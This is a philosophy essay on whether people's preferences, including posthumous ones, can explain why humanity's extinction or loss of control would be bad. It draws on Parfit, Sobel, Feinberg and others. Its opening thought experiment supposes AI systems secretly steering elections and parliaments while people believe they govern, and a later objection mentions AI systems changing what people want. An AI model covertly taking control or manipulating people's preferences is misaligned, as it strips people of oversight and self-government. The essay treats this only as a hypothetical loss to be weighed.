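# Can individual preferences account for concern about humanity's collective fate?

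## What it means to count preferences about a future one never sees

Many people think it would be bad if humanity died out or lost control of its future, even if nobody suffered. Some philosophers explain this by saying that humanity has value beyond that of the people in it. Others hold that outcomes are good or bad only for individual people and other beings, so they have to say for whom the loss would be bad, and why. One answer is that people have preferences about what happens after they die, and a future without humans, or one that humans don't control, may be bad for them because it goes against those preferences. This idea comes from the philosophy of well-being, which studies what makes a life good for the person living it. Economists deal with similar preferences when they put a price on a polluted coastline, as do judges when they interpret wills.

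Two imagined futures, set a few centuries from now, show the difficulty. In the first, people direct their civilization. They argue about where it should go, hold elections and choose which projects to fund, and what they decide is roughly what happens. In the second, AI systems direct it without anyone noticing. Parliaments still sit and people still vote, but the AI systems determine which options come up and which one wins. Everything else is the same. Both futures have the same number of people, who live equally long and have equally good experiences, including the experience of running their own affairs.

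The second future is a simplified version of an outcome that people who study AI risk take seriously. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic way of regaining it. They add that this could happen while humans survive and prosper. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people in the second future have lost control even if the AI systems happen to give them everything they would have chosen, because they no longer make the choices. A real loss of control would probably also change how life felt. The example leaves that out so that nobody can attribute the difference between the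 futures to someone's unhappiness.

What, then, can someone who cares only about individuals say is worse about the second?

### Humanity and its members

One answer comes from holism about value, the view that a whole, such as humanity, can have value beyond the sum of its members' interests. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) defends a view of this kind, arguing that trying to sustain humanity is the right response to the "final value of humanity itself", meaning the value it has for its own sake. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers readily write as though humanity were a sort of corporation that continues while its members come and go. She herself compares it to a forest, which lasts as long as new trees grow, even though every tree eventually dies. A holist can similarly say that something has gone wrong with humanity in the second future even though each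 person is thriving. Since humanity survives in both futures, the holist must also assume that running its own affairs is part of what makes humanity valuable.

Individualism about value is the view that an outcome is good or bad only insofar as it is good or bad for individual beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* quotes a version from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that the goodness or badness of anything derives from its actual or possible contribution to human life and its quality. Individualists can still care about groups. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, argues that groups have rights that do not reduce to the rights of individuals, but that those rights are ultimately justified by the interests of the individuals concerned. So an individualist can talk about humanity's right to steer itself, but she cannot say that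 losing it is bad if no individual has lost anything.

One popular view, the experience requirement, holds that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) expresses the reasoning as a question: "if I never feel its impact, how can it have affected me?" Hedonists, who take well-being to be the balance of pleasure over pain, accept the requirement. They should conclude that two futures are equally good for the people in them if those people's experiences are the same in both.

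The usual reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give you whatever experiences you value most, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, and you would not know you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not merely to have the impression of doing them. The second future resembles an experience machine that simulates only one part of life, because people really eat, work and fall in love but only seem to govern. Hedonists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people get more pleasure when they stop chasing it and value novels and friendships for their own sake, so the dislike of the machine may be a useful habit and no guide to what is good for anyone. Someone convinced by this can coherently say the same about the dislike of the second future.

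### Getting what one wants without knowing it

Individualists who need to go further often turn to the preference theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes better when what she wants is the case, whether or not she learns of it. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* sets out the standard version, in which the stronger the desire, the more its fulfilment benefits her and the more its frustration harms her. Philosophers agree less about whether it matters how long she has held the desire.

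The word "satisfied" is ambiguous here because it can describe a preference or a person. Suppose a father wants his daughter's flight to land safely. It lands at noon, which satisfies his preference, but his phone is dead and he doesn't feel satisfied until he hears the news at seven. Now suppose instead that the airline mistakenly tells him the plane has landed while it is still circling with a failed engine. He feels satisfied, but his preference has not yet been fulfilled. Most people in the second future are like the misinformed father. They want to run their civilization and feel as content as if they did, but they don't run it. A preference theorist can say that this is bad for them.

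Other individualists could reach the same verdict by appealing to a list of things that are good for people. Such lists often include knowledge, accomplishment and autonomy, and the inhabitants of the second future seem to have little of any of them. But these are goods in the inhabitants' own lives, so they don't explain why a person alive today should mind who is in charge three hundred years from now, or what anyone loses if humanity ends painlessly and there are no inhabitants at all. Preferences seem able to cover both cases, which is their main attraction for an individualist.

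Preferences come in several kinds. A personal preference is about what the person holding it does or gets, as when a woman wants the window seat. An external preference is about what other people do or get, as when she wants her brother to give up smoking. Both terms come from Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), though according to the dictionary entry reprinted in BLTC Research's *Preference*, critics have doubted that the line between them is clear. A remote preference is about a state of affairs the person will never experience, as when she hopes that a schoolfriend she will never hear of again is happy. A posthumous preference is one she holds while alive about what happens after her death, as when she wants her sister to take the dog.

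The categories overlap. A wish held today that people should still run their own affairs in the year 2400 is external, remote and posthumous. A citizen of the second future who wishes that "we" should be in charge has a preference that is harder to classify. It is partly about what she does herself, and it counts as remote only because she never learns the truth about her own parliament.

It also matters what people want to last. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species goes on without complex language, art or science, and she suspects many people would say that humanity had not survived. So a person who "wants humanity to survive" might want the species to continue, its arts and sciences to continue, or humans to keep governing themselves, and a single future can fulfil one of these wishes while frustrating another. A holist can settle by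 argument which of them matters, but an individualist who relies on preferences has to find out which of them people hold.

### The explanation in three steps

The individualist explanation of concern about humanity's fate runs as follows.

1. People have preferences about humanity's fate.
2. Fulfilling those preferences is good for the people who hold them, or is something that others owe them.
3. Added up over everyone who holds them, the preferences are weighty enough to match the holist's concern.

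A holist who ranks extinction among the worst things that could happen will not be satisfied with an account on which it is a mild disappointment to many people.

A simple formula makes the adding-up explicit. The value of an outcome is a sum over persons, with each person contributing the weight of her preference multiplied by the degree to which the outcome fulfils it:

V(O) = Σᵢ wᵢ × fᵢ(O)

Here O is the outcome, wᵢ is the weight of person i's preference, and fᵢ(O) is a number from 0 (wholly frustrated) to 1 (wholly fulfilled). If each person has several preferences, the sum runs over those too. For example, four people might have different views on who should direct civilization. Ruth strongly prefers that humans do it, Owen slightly prefers that humans do it, Pilar has no preference, and Karl prefers that AI systems do it.

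| Person | Weight | Fulfilment if people direct | Fulfilment if AI systems direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Owen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pilar | 0 | – | – |
| Karl | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 4 | 1 |

The people-run future scores 3 higher, and the calculation doesn't include anyone's feelings. Karl gets his wish in the AI-run future even though he never finds out. Fractions can represent mixed arrangements. If people kept a working veto and AI systems did the rest, one might enter a half for everyone who cares, for a total of 2.5.

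Experiences are no longer equal if the AI systems run the hospitals a little better. Each of the four gives good health a weight of 10, and gets 0.8 of it in the people-run future and 0.9 in the AI-run one. Health then adds 32 to the people-run future's total and 36 to the AI-run future's, so the AI-run future wins by 37 to 36. On the preference account, a modest gain in health can outweigh humanity's control over its own future, depending on the weights, whereas a holist can refuse this trade.

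A bigger population does not by itself change the result. If there were two billion people like each of these four, the AI-run future would still win, by two billion. Adding people who care about humanity's fate and have no stake in the hospitals would help. The dead are the obvious candidates, which is one reason posthumous preferences matter so much to the individualist's case. The arithmetic also requires putting different people's weights on one scale, which is hard in practice.

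### Good for her, or owed to her

There are two different reasons for including Ruth's 3 in the sum, which Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, calls the welfarist thought and the autonomy-based thought. The welfarist thought is that getting what she wants makes Ruth's life go better, and that morality is about making lives go better. The autonomy-based thought is that Ruth should decide for herself what matters to her and how to use whatever say she is due. The two thoughts lead to the same recommendations if everything a person cares about is part of her well-being, but Sobel argues that not everything is. A person offered the choice between saving 10,000 acres of rain forest and an important boost to her career might choose the forest without supposing that it would do more for her own life.

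The welfare reading would give the individualist the person she is looking for, one whose life the second future makes worse, but it is hard to believe when that future is far away. J. P. Griffin, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), writes that he wants our successors in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, as any moderately decent person would, but that their flourishing surely will not improve his own life. His point does not depend on the experience requirement, because he thinks an account of well-being as a list of goods also excludes the wish, which fits none of the goods listed. Many preference theorists likewise limit which preferences bear on a person's own good, and a strict enough limit would exclude most wishes about humanity's fate.

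Sobel gives a further reason not to treat everything a person wants as her interest, using an example from Allan Gibbard. Iago wants all of a cake. Desdemona wants it split evenly, purely because that would be fair, though she would gladly eat it all if it were otherwise going to waste. If both wishes measure well-being, the natural compromise is halfway between them, and Iago gets three quarters. Suppose Desdemona decides that morality requires this split and so comes to want it. The next compromise gives Iago seven eighths, and each time she adopts the new compromise her share halves again, so she loses her cake because she is fair-minded. Much of people's concern for humanity probably resembles Desdemona's concern for fairness more than Iago's appetite, so the welfare reading risks misdescribing the people it relies on.

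Sobel's alternative, the autonomy principle, lets an informed person direct her share of moral weight wherever she likes, provided she understands how it will be combined with everyone else's. He compares the welfarist to a waiter who takes an order for salad, asks what the customer would want if health were no object, and brings ice cream. Under the autonomy principle, people choose how to use a fixed amount of weight. If each of the four people has ten points to spend, Ruth can still put three on human direction, but then she has only seven left for her health. When everyone's points are divided this way, the AI-run future wins by 32.5 to 32. If Ruth moves one more point from her health to humanity, the people-run future wins by 32.2 to 31.6.

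On this respect reading, the claim rests on Ruth's standing as someone who forms her own aims. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which asks whether beings without feelings could have a good of their own, draws on John Rawls's description of citizens who regard themselves as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims". That description doesn't depend on how the person feels, or even on how well her life is going. An individualist could therefore accept that the experience requirement is true of well-being and still hold that the second future wrongs people, much as giving away a friend's secret wrongs her even if she never hears of it.

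The respect reading also has problems. Some things that matter greatly to one person make no moral demand on anyone else, as Sobel concedes to T. M. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel, and a say over the whole course of civilization is a lot to demand. Respect is also usually something people show or fail to show each other. If a society drifted into the second future without anyone deciding that it should, it is unclear who failed to respect whom. Sobel can avoid this problem because he still wants to promote what people choose, so their claims still count in the sum. Someone who thinks of respect as a limit on how we may treat people would find the formula much less useful.

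On either reading, the individualist faces an awkward question about why Ruth has her preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aristotle's remark that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire", meaning that people want things because they think them good. Ruth may well want humans to run their civilization because she thinks humanity's self-government is valuable in itself, which the holist accepts and the individualist denies. The individualist would then be counting a preference that, on the individualist's own view, rests on a mistake. Counting only the preferences Ruth would have if she were fully informed would not remove the mistake, since theories of that sort usually supply people only with non-evaluative facts. This is less of a problem on the respect reading, because people are entitled to a say even when they are wrong. On the welfare reading,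 it is harder to see why a mistaken belief about humanity's value should make humanity's fate part of how Ruth's own life goes.

### Where the explanation could fail

Each of the main objections has a case that tests it.

| Objection | Case |
|---|---|
| Some wishes concern things too far from a person's life to be part of her own good. | A stranger who recovers, unseen, from an illness |
| Once a person is dead there is nobody left to harm. | A life's work that comes to ruin after its maker's death |
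| If the dead do have claims, those claims may have to give way to the living. | Wills and charitable trusts |
| People may want humanity to go on only because their own projects depend on it. | A world in which nobody can have children |
| Wanting human successors and not AI ones may be mere prejudice. | The refusal of AI successors |
| Counting wishes about other people's lives counts some people twice. | Preferences about how other people live |
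| A great many faint wishes may not add up to anything reliable. | The Exxon Valdez oil spill |
| Most people may not have the preference, or may hold it weakly. | Surveys about extinction and control over AI |
| Wishes for a longer and healthier life may outweigh it. | Nick Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence |
| People who lose control gradually may come to want what they get. | AI systems that change what people want |

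## A stranger's unseen recovery and the limits of a person's own good

In an example from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, you meet a stranger who has what everyone believes is a fatal disease. You feel for her and strongly want her to recover. You never see her again, and she later recovers without your ever hearing about it. Parfit used the case against the simplest preference theory of well-being, which puts no restriction on what the preferences may be about. On that theory, her recovery made your life go better. Parfit thought this implausible and rejected the theory. Most philosophers who write about well-being agree with him about the case, but they haven't agreed on a replacement, and Heathwood (2020) writes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that the problem still has no received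 solution.

A wish for humanity to survive another five hundred years is much like the wish about the stranger. It is mostly about other people, and whoever has it will never learn whether it came true. If the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit you, humanity's survival presumably doesn't benefit the people alive today who hope for it. In that case, an individualist can't explain their concern by saying extinction would be bad for them.

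### Counting every preference

A preference theorist can't rely very heavily on the experience requirement to explain why the stranger's recovery does nothing for you. If only what you experience could affect your well-being, nothing would be wrong for a man whose wife secretly despises him and whose colleagues mock him when he leaves the room. As Lukas points out in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (2010), one of the main attractions of the preference theory is that it explains what is wrong with that man's life. He wants love and respect, and he doesn't have them. Anyone who wants to keep that explanation needs some other reason to exclude the stranger's recovery from your own good.

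Perhaps the reason is that the recovery isn't about you. We can test this by changing the story so that you hear the news. Heathwood finds it more plausible that you benefit in that version. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, does not, even if you have kept hoping for years and learn of the recovery as soon as it happens. The news would probably cheer you up, but that is a separate benefit, which a hedonist would also count.

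Lukas accepts what nearly everyone else rejects, that the stranger's cure is good for Parfit. On his theory, every satisfied desire adds to the value of a person's life and every frustrated one subtracts from it, whatever the desire is about. He wants people in the twenty-ninth century to flourish, and he holds that it is good for him if they do. The view is a little less odd than it sounds, because he thinks the combination of the cure and Parfit's desire for it is good for Parfit, not the cure by itself.

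An individualist could stop here, since on Lukas's theory everyone who wants humanity to survive has something to lose if it doesn't. But Lukas also has to accept that a person benefits if she wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime and it is, or if she wants Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue and it was. Someone who hopes for humanity's survival and someone who hopes for a prime number of atoms would then stand to lose the same kind of thing, and would differ only in how much they care. This is consistent, but it is very different from what people seem to mean when they say that the end of humanity would be terrible.

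### Preferences about one's own life

Parfit's own proposal, the Success Theory, counts only a person's preferences about her own life, so it excludes her wish that a stranger recover. If she strongly wants other people not to deceive her and they do, that is bad for her even if she never finds out, because the wish was about how her own life goes.

It is not always clear which preferences are about one's own life. Suppose you want a life in which all your wishes come true, whatever they are about. The stranger's recovery, if you wished for it, would then seem to count toward your own good again. Parfit replies that this isn't really a wish about your own life, and compares it to a Cambridge change, in which something new becomes true of a thing without the thing itself changing. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek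 would later get cut, but Confucius himself hasn't changed.

Parfit then imagines being an exile who wants his children's lives to go well but can never hear from them. If an avalanche kills one of them, this isn't bad for him on the Success Theory, however much he would have grieved had he known. But suppose he had tried hard to give them a good start, and their lives go badly partly because of mistakes he made. The education he chose leaves one of them unemployable, and another becomes a petty thief. One of his strongest wishes was to be a successful parent, and he wasn't one, so his life has gone worse without his knowing it. Parfit thinks it makes no difference if all this happens after he is dead, which raises a separate puzzle about when the harm occurs. On the Success Theory, then, an outcome can affect how well a person's life goes even if it is far away and they never learn of it,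 so long as it bears on whether they succeeded at something.

### The father and the insurance policy

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, reached a stricter rule by a different argument. His main example, which Heathwood (2011) discusses in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, is a man who wants more than anything for his four sons to attend an expensive college. He has no money except a large life insurance policy, so he ends his own life and makes it look like an accident. The sons all graduate and live happily. This looks like a clear case of self-sacrifice, but it couldn't count as one under the preference theories Overvold was criticizing, because they equated a person's interest with what she would most want to do, all things considered, if she were fully informed.

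The problem extends to every act of self-sacrifice. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* sets out Overvold's three conditions for self-sacrifice. The person acts voluntarily, she expects to lose by it, and she correctly predicts that she could have done something better for herself. But Overvold argues that if she acts voluntarily, she is doing what she most wants to do, and if she is also well informed, a desire theory implies that she is doing what is best for her. Self-sacrifice is then impossible by definition, including sacrifice for humanity's sake. Richard Brandt, who had defended a theory of this kind, accepted the criticism.

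Overvold's remedy is to count only a person's desires for things that can be the case at a given time only if she exists then. Her desire to eat a good meal counts, because she can't be eating when she doesn't exist. The father's desire about his sons doesn't count, because they can attend college whether or not he is alive. By dying, he therefore gave up things that were in his own interest and gained nothing that was. The rule also excludes your desire for the stranger's recovery, since the stranger can recover whether or not you exist, and it excludes everything that happens after a person's death, as Overvold thought it should.

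Heathwood objects that Overvold's rule excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as badly as they want anything for themselves, and it is strange to deny that things go well for them, in at least that respect, when it does. Barrett, following David Velleman, notes that the rule also excludes too little. A person can do her duty only while she exists, so if she wants above all to do her duty, the rule implies that she benefits by doing it even when it ruins her.

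Heathwood also argues that self-sacrifice can be explained without a restriction. The theories Overvold attacked define the better future for a person as the one the person prefers now. A preference theorist can instead compare how well each future satisfies all the desires the person would have in it. Suppose the father's wish for his sons has a strength of 50, so dying gives him 50. If he lived, he would have decades of satisfied desires worth 400, less 100 for the failure of his plan and the guilt that followed, leaving 300. He knowingly prefers to die even though living would be better for him, so his death is a self-sacrifice.

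People who give up a lot for humanity can therefore make real sacrifices even if all their preferences count. But Heathwood's reply doesn't help with the stranger, because her recovery still counts as a small benefit to you when you add up your life on this method. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) treats wishes about remote things as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

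### Aims, awareness and whose sake a wish is for

Preference theorists have tried at least three other ways to exclude the stranger's recovery from your own good. One is to count aims instead of desires. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, explains the idea with a man called Zed who wants his family to cremate him. Zed has an aim because he has acted on his desire by telling people about it. You did nothing to bring about the stranger's recovery, so it was never your aim.

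Telling people takes little effort, and it seems odd that so little could determine whether an outcome is part of someone's good. In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore suggests a way to make this a matter of degree. He argues that achieving a goal benefits a person more the more she has invested in it, and he measures investment by what she gave up, not by how hard she worked. A doctor who turned down a comfortable practice to fight malaria would benefit more from its eradication than a colleague who worked just as hard but gave up nothing. However, the sports fan is a problem for this view too, since watching the match isn't a way of pursuing victory.

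Heathwood's own solution lets a person's desires be about anything, including other people and moral causes, but requires that she be aware of getting what she wants. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a similar requirement, that well-being exists only when a person desires something and is aware of it at the same time. On Heathwood's solution, a fan benefits when she sees her team win, and you don't benefit from a stranger's recovery if you never hear of it. But it also implies that you aren't harmed if your spouse has an affair and you never find out. Heathwood admits that anyone who thinks you are harmed will have to reject the solution. It also loses much of the preference theory's advantage over hedonism, which likewise implies that you can't be harmed by something you never learn about.

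Barrett proposes asking for whose sake a person desires something. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. He wants the same thing in both cases and may want it just as strongly, so Barrett concludes that a desire can have a target, the person for whose sake one has it, as well as a person who has it, an object and a strength. Only what you want for your own sake is part of your good. Your desire for the stranger's recovery was for her sake, so her recovery wasn't good for you, whether or not you heard about it. Some desires have no particular person as their target, and Barrett says one could describe these as desires for the sake of the world.

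### Three people who want humanity to last

Imagine three people alive today who all want humanity to still exist in 2500. Irena has spent thirty years building early-warning systems for pandemics because she wants humanity to last, and she turned down easier, better-paid work to do it. Samuel has two children and wants their descendants to have a world to live in. Joan hopes humanity survives and says so if the subject comes up, but she has never done anything about it. If humanity dies out painlessly in 2450, is that bad for any of them?

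If every preference counts, humanity's extinction is bad for Irena, Samuel and Joan in proportion to how much they cared about its survival. On the Success Theory, whether it is bad for Irena depends on the cause. If humanity dies out in a pandemic that her system should have caught, her life failed in one of the ways she most wanted it to succeed. If an asteroid causes the extinction, she is more like the exile whose child dies in an avalanche. Samuel wanted to be a good father, and he was one, whatever happened four centuries later. Joan could say that she wants to have belonged to a species that lasted, but Parfit would reply that this is no more about her own life than the cut cheek is about Confucius.

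Overvold's rule excludes the outcome for all three, because humanity can exist in 2500 without them. It counts Irena's wish to do the work, but not her wish that the work succeed after her death. A rule about aims readily includes Irena. It might include Samuel if he saw raising children as his way of keeping humanity going, but it excludes Joan. She could sign a petition, which is about as much as Zed did, but on Portmore's measure that would count for almost nothing.

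None of them will be around to learn what happened, so an awareness requirement excludes them all. Barrett's answer depends on their motives. Irena has put so much into the cause that she may want it to succeed partly for her own sake. Samuel wants it to succeed for his descendants' sake, and Joan wants it for nobody in particular.

| Preferences that count | Irena, who gave her career | Samuel, the parent | Joan, the well-wisher |
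|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those about one's own life | If her own work failed | No | No |
| Those for things that require one's existence | No | No | No |
| Those one has worked for | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Those whose fulfilment one is aware of | No | No | No |
| Those one has for one's own sake | Partly | No | No |

Very few people are like Irena, so an individualist who counts only preferences like hers loses nearly all of the total. Suppose a town has 100,000 people. Ten of them, including Irena, have given their careers to humanity's survival and want it with a weight of 8, 40,000 are parents who want it with a weight of 3, and everyone else wants it with a weight of 1. The total is 180,070 if everyone's preferences count, but only 80 if the count is limited to those ten.

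Even the larger figure depends on how one measures the strength of Joan's wish. Heathwood borrows a case from Fred Feldman about Lois, who is looking at a dinosaur skeleton when she overhears another visitor say how horrible it would be if one ate you. She agrees that she wouldn't want that. If strength depends on what a person would choose, this is one of her strongest desires, since she would give up almost anything to avoid such a death. Yet she knows there is no danger and feels nothing about it, and it would be absurd to say that forming and satisfying this desire has made her day enormously better. Heathwood concludes that only the things a person is genuinely drawn to or averse to matter for her well-being. Joan might choose humanity's survival over nearly anything else if asked, but otherwise hardly think about it. On Heathwood's measure, her wish would then count very little toward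 her well-being, even if nothing else excluded it.

A holist will say that these theories badly undercount people's concern for humanity. Barrett's version is especially awkward because the less selfish someone's concern is, the less it counts toward her well-being. But a defender of the restrictions can answer that they work as intended. They are meant to measure how well Joan's life went, and it is quite believable that an event in 2450 made her life no worse. This excludes her concern for humanity from moral consideration only if her well-being is the only thing about her that matters morally.

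### A claim without a benefit

Sobel thinks this assumption is the mistake. He argues that some of what a person cares about must lie outside her well-being, or self-sacrifice would be impossible, and that it is then no longer obvious why morality should consider only her well-being. His autonomy principle lets people decide where to put their share of moral weight, and it avoids the problem because it isn't a theory of well-being. He points out that someone might want to accomplish something entirely by herself and so not want others to give her goal any weight, even though her life would go better if she succeeded. Joan, by contrast, can give some of her weight to humanity's survival even if she would gain nothing from it. Heathwood likewise allows that burying Zed might be wrong because it breaks a promise, violates his rights or goes against his wishes, even if it does him no harm.

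This fits Parfit's case better than the unrestricted theory does, because it doesn't imply that the stranger's recovery was good for you. But it suggests that your wish gave other people some reason to help her, which is doubtful. Her doctor already had an excellent reason to help, since she would otherwise die. If the doctor had one dose and two equally sick patients, it would be unfair to choose the one who had met more sympathetic travellers. Dworkin objected to counting external preferences partly because of this kind of unfairness. In a painless extinction, however, there may be nobody in the stranger's position, because nobody suffers and the people who would have lived are never born. Wishes like Joan's may then be most of what an individualist can count.

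Strictly speaking, someone who counts Joan's wish as a reason against humanity's end isn't an individualist, because that end wasn't bad for Joan. To remain one, she would have to broaden individualism to the view that outcomes matter only because of what individuals have at stake in them, whether that is their well-being or a claim to have their wishes taken into account.

The broader view still differs from holism, because it gives humanity no value of its own that could override what individuals want. Suppose nobody had ever cared whether humanity lasted. A holist would still think its painless end was a loss, but someone who counts only benefits and claims would have little or no reason to think so. Now suppose nearly everyone came to want humanity to die out. On the broader view, their wishes would count in favour of extinction, whereas a holist would say they were wrong to want it.

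This difference is easy to overlook when explaining why Joan's wish deserves weight and the wish for a prime number of atoms doesn't. The natural explanation, that humanity's survival is worth wanting and a prime number of atoms isn't, relies on the judgement about humanity's value that the individualist was trying to avoid. The autonomy principle makes that judgement unnecessary. Anyone who cares about the atoms is free to spend some of his share on them, but few people would give up much of their say over their own health and families to do so, while Joan might well give it up for humanity.

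## A life's work ruined after death

Irena, Samuel and Joan will be dead long before 2500, and so will everyone else alive today. Their wishes about that time can count when it comes only if a person's wishes still count after death. Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, deny that anything after your death can be good or bad for you. Philosophers are more divided, partly because of two cases in Joel Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977).

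Feinberg compared two cases. In both, a man spends thirty years building an institution, partly for the good he thinks it does and partly for his own glory. In the first case, it collapses in disgrace a month before he dies, but his friends hide the news and he dies contented. In the second, it is flourishing when he dies, but it starts to fail a month later and is gone within a year, along with his good name. Feinberg thought hardly anyone would dispute that the first collapse harmed the man, and he saw no relevant difference between the two cases.

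### From the first collapse to the second

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The collapse a month before the founder's death harms him, although he never learns of it.
2. The collapse after his death differs only in that he is no longer alive when it happens.
3. That difference doesn't affect whether a collapse harms him.
4. So the collapse after his death harms him too.

A hedonist will reject the first premise because the founder felt nothing. Feinberg defends the premise with a case like that of the man whose colleagues mock him when he leaves the room. In Feinberg's case, someone libels you to hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. You never find out, but you have still lost the good name you wanted.

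Some philosophers are so sure that nothing can harm the dead that they conclude the first collapse didn't harm the founder either. Heathwood notes that the argument then becomes a defence of the experience requirement.

The second premise requires the two cases to match closely. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that being unaware of an event isn't the same as being unaffected by it. A living man in disgrace may get colder looks and fewer invitations without knowing why, and perhaps only these effects make the first collapse seem harmful. For the comparison to work, the founder's friends have to shield him from all of these effects.

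The third premise is the hardest to defend. When the institution collapses in the second case, there is no founder for it to be bad for. Epicurus argued similarly that death itself is nothing to us, since we and our deaths never exist together. Levenbook, in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, points out that the sceptic must assume that no event after a person's life has ended can lower that person's welfare. Anyone still undecided about the founder needs a reason to accept that assumption.

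Different cases suggest different answers. Geoffrey Scarre, in *The vulnerability of the dead*, imagines King Priam of Troy dying happy while the Greek fleet is still at sea. The Greeks are about to destroy everything he cared about, and it seems wrong to say that all was well with him. Scarre also imagines a painter, Vin Gough, who craves the approval of critics, dies poor and despairing, and becomes famous afterwards. The fame seems to have done him no good.

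Scarre's explanation is that the painter's misery was the most important fact about his life, whereas the most important fact about Priam's was that the things he built didn't last. If Vin Gough had been confident of his talent and painted for posterity, his later fame would have been good for him. On this account, what happens after death matters most for people like Irena, whose main aim was always something that would outlast her.

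### Who suffers the harm, and when

Luper (2012), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, sets out the sceptic's argument that nothing that happens after your death can harm you. If an event harms you, you must suffer the harm at some time, either while you are alive or when you don't exist. If you suffer it while you are alive, an event after your death has affected an earlier time, and causes don't work backwards. Suffering it when you don't exist also seems impossible.

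In 1977 Feinberg answered that the true subjects of harm are interests, and that the founder's interest in his institution can outlast him. He had abandoned this view by the time he published *Harm to Others* in 1984. According to Heathwood, he had come to think it sounded "as if each interest were a little person in its own right".

He turned instead to George Pitcher's answer in a 1984 article, "The Misfortunes of the Dead". Pitcher distinguished the post-mortem person, who is dead, from the ante-mortem person, who was once alive (Hauskeller 2017). The ruin of the institution is a misfortune for the ante-mortem person, the man who spent thirty years on it.

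This doesn't require backward causation. In an example of Heathwood's, Mia lights a cigarette and says it is the last she will ever smoke. Five years later she smokes another. She has made it true that the earlier cigarette wasn't her last, but she hasn't changed the past. It was true all along that it wasn't her last, although nobody knew. Similarly, it was true all along that the founder's wish would not be fulfilled. If it is bad for a person to have such a wish, it was bad for him during the years he had it.

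The sceptic James Stacey Taylor accepts the point about cigarettes but doubts that it carries over to harm. Heathwood thinks it does, because anyone who believes that a frustrated desire is bad for the person who has it already accepts everything the argument depends on. Walter Glannon, whom Scarre discusses, objects that harm is a change for the worse in someone's body or mind, and the founder underwent no such change. But this was also true in the first case, so the objection is to the first premise.

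There are other ways to date the harm, and each has a difficulty.

| When the founder suffers the harm | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| While he wants the institution to last | People don't usually think they have missed out on something until the event itself |
| When the institution collapses | He doesn't exist then |
| Over both periods, taken together | He doesn't exist for part of the time |
| At no time | Headaches are bad at particular times, so this harm would need to be a special exception |

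Dating the harm to the event also gives odd results for the living. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne has recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers. She learns that the team played in the 2018 World Series and hopes they won it, but they lost. If the harm occurs at the time of the event, she was worse off in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

The date of a harm may not matter much when adding up who loses what. Kultgen points out that people who disagree about when a harm occurs can still agree about how large it is.

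*Dead and Gone* (2011), a paper in the journal *Utilitas*, avoids the problem by denying that events after death affect a person's welfare. On this view, the founder's desire was already satisfied or frustrated when he died, and the later collapse only shows other people which.

This is plausible if the institution was already bankrupt when he died and nobody had checked the books. It is harder to accept in a third case of Feinberg's, in which enemies break their solemn promises to the founder after his death and spread lies to ruin what he built. They could still have kept their word on the day he died, so it isn't clear what fact about his life the ruin reveals. Likewise, a pandemic in 2450 might reveal that Irena's warning system never worked, but if a later government had shut down a good system, the pandemic would reveal something about the government and nothing about her.

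Feinberg used the third case to argue that we can at least wrong the dead. Breaking a promise wrongs someone, and it is hard to see whom if not the person who was promised. Like burying Zed, breaking the promise could be a wrong without being a harm. But the problem of the missing subject applies here too, since someone who thinks that nothing can harm a person who doesn't exist may also think that nobody can violate such a person's rights.

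### Rosa and the cult

Kultgen argues that posthumous harm would have an absurd consequence. Suppose Rosa achieves all her goals and dies contented at a hundred. Her only wish about what happens afterwards is a weak one, that people speak well of her whenever they speak of her. Nearly everyone forgets her, but some neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult that denounces her every day. If her life was worth 1,000,000 and each day's denunciations take away 1, the total falls below zero after about 2,740 years, and Rosa turns out to have had a life that wasn't worth living.

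If that were right, Rosa could have had good reason to kill herself at thirty, giving up seventy excellent years to avoid insults she would never hear.

Kultgen uses an example to challenge the suggestion that a wish can fail only once, so that the first insult does all the harm. Michael and Dwight both have partners who secretly cheat on them. Michael's partner kisses someone once, while Dwight's has an affair for years. If secret infidelity harms the two men at all, it surely harms Dwight more.

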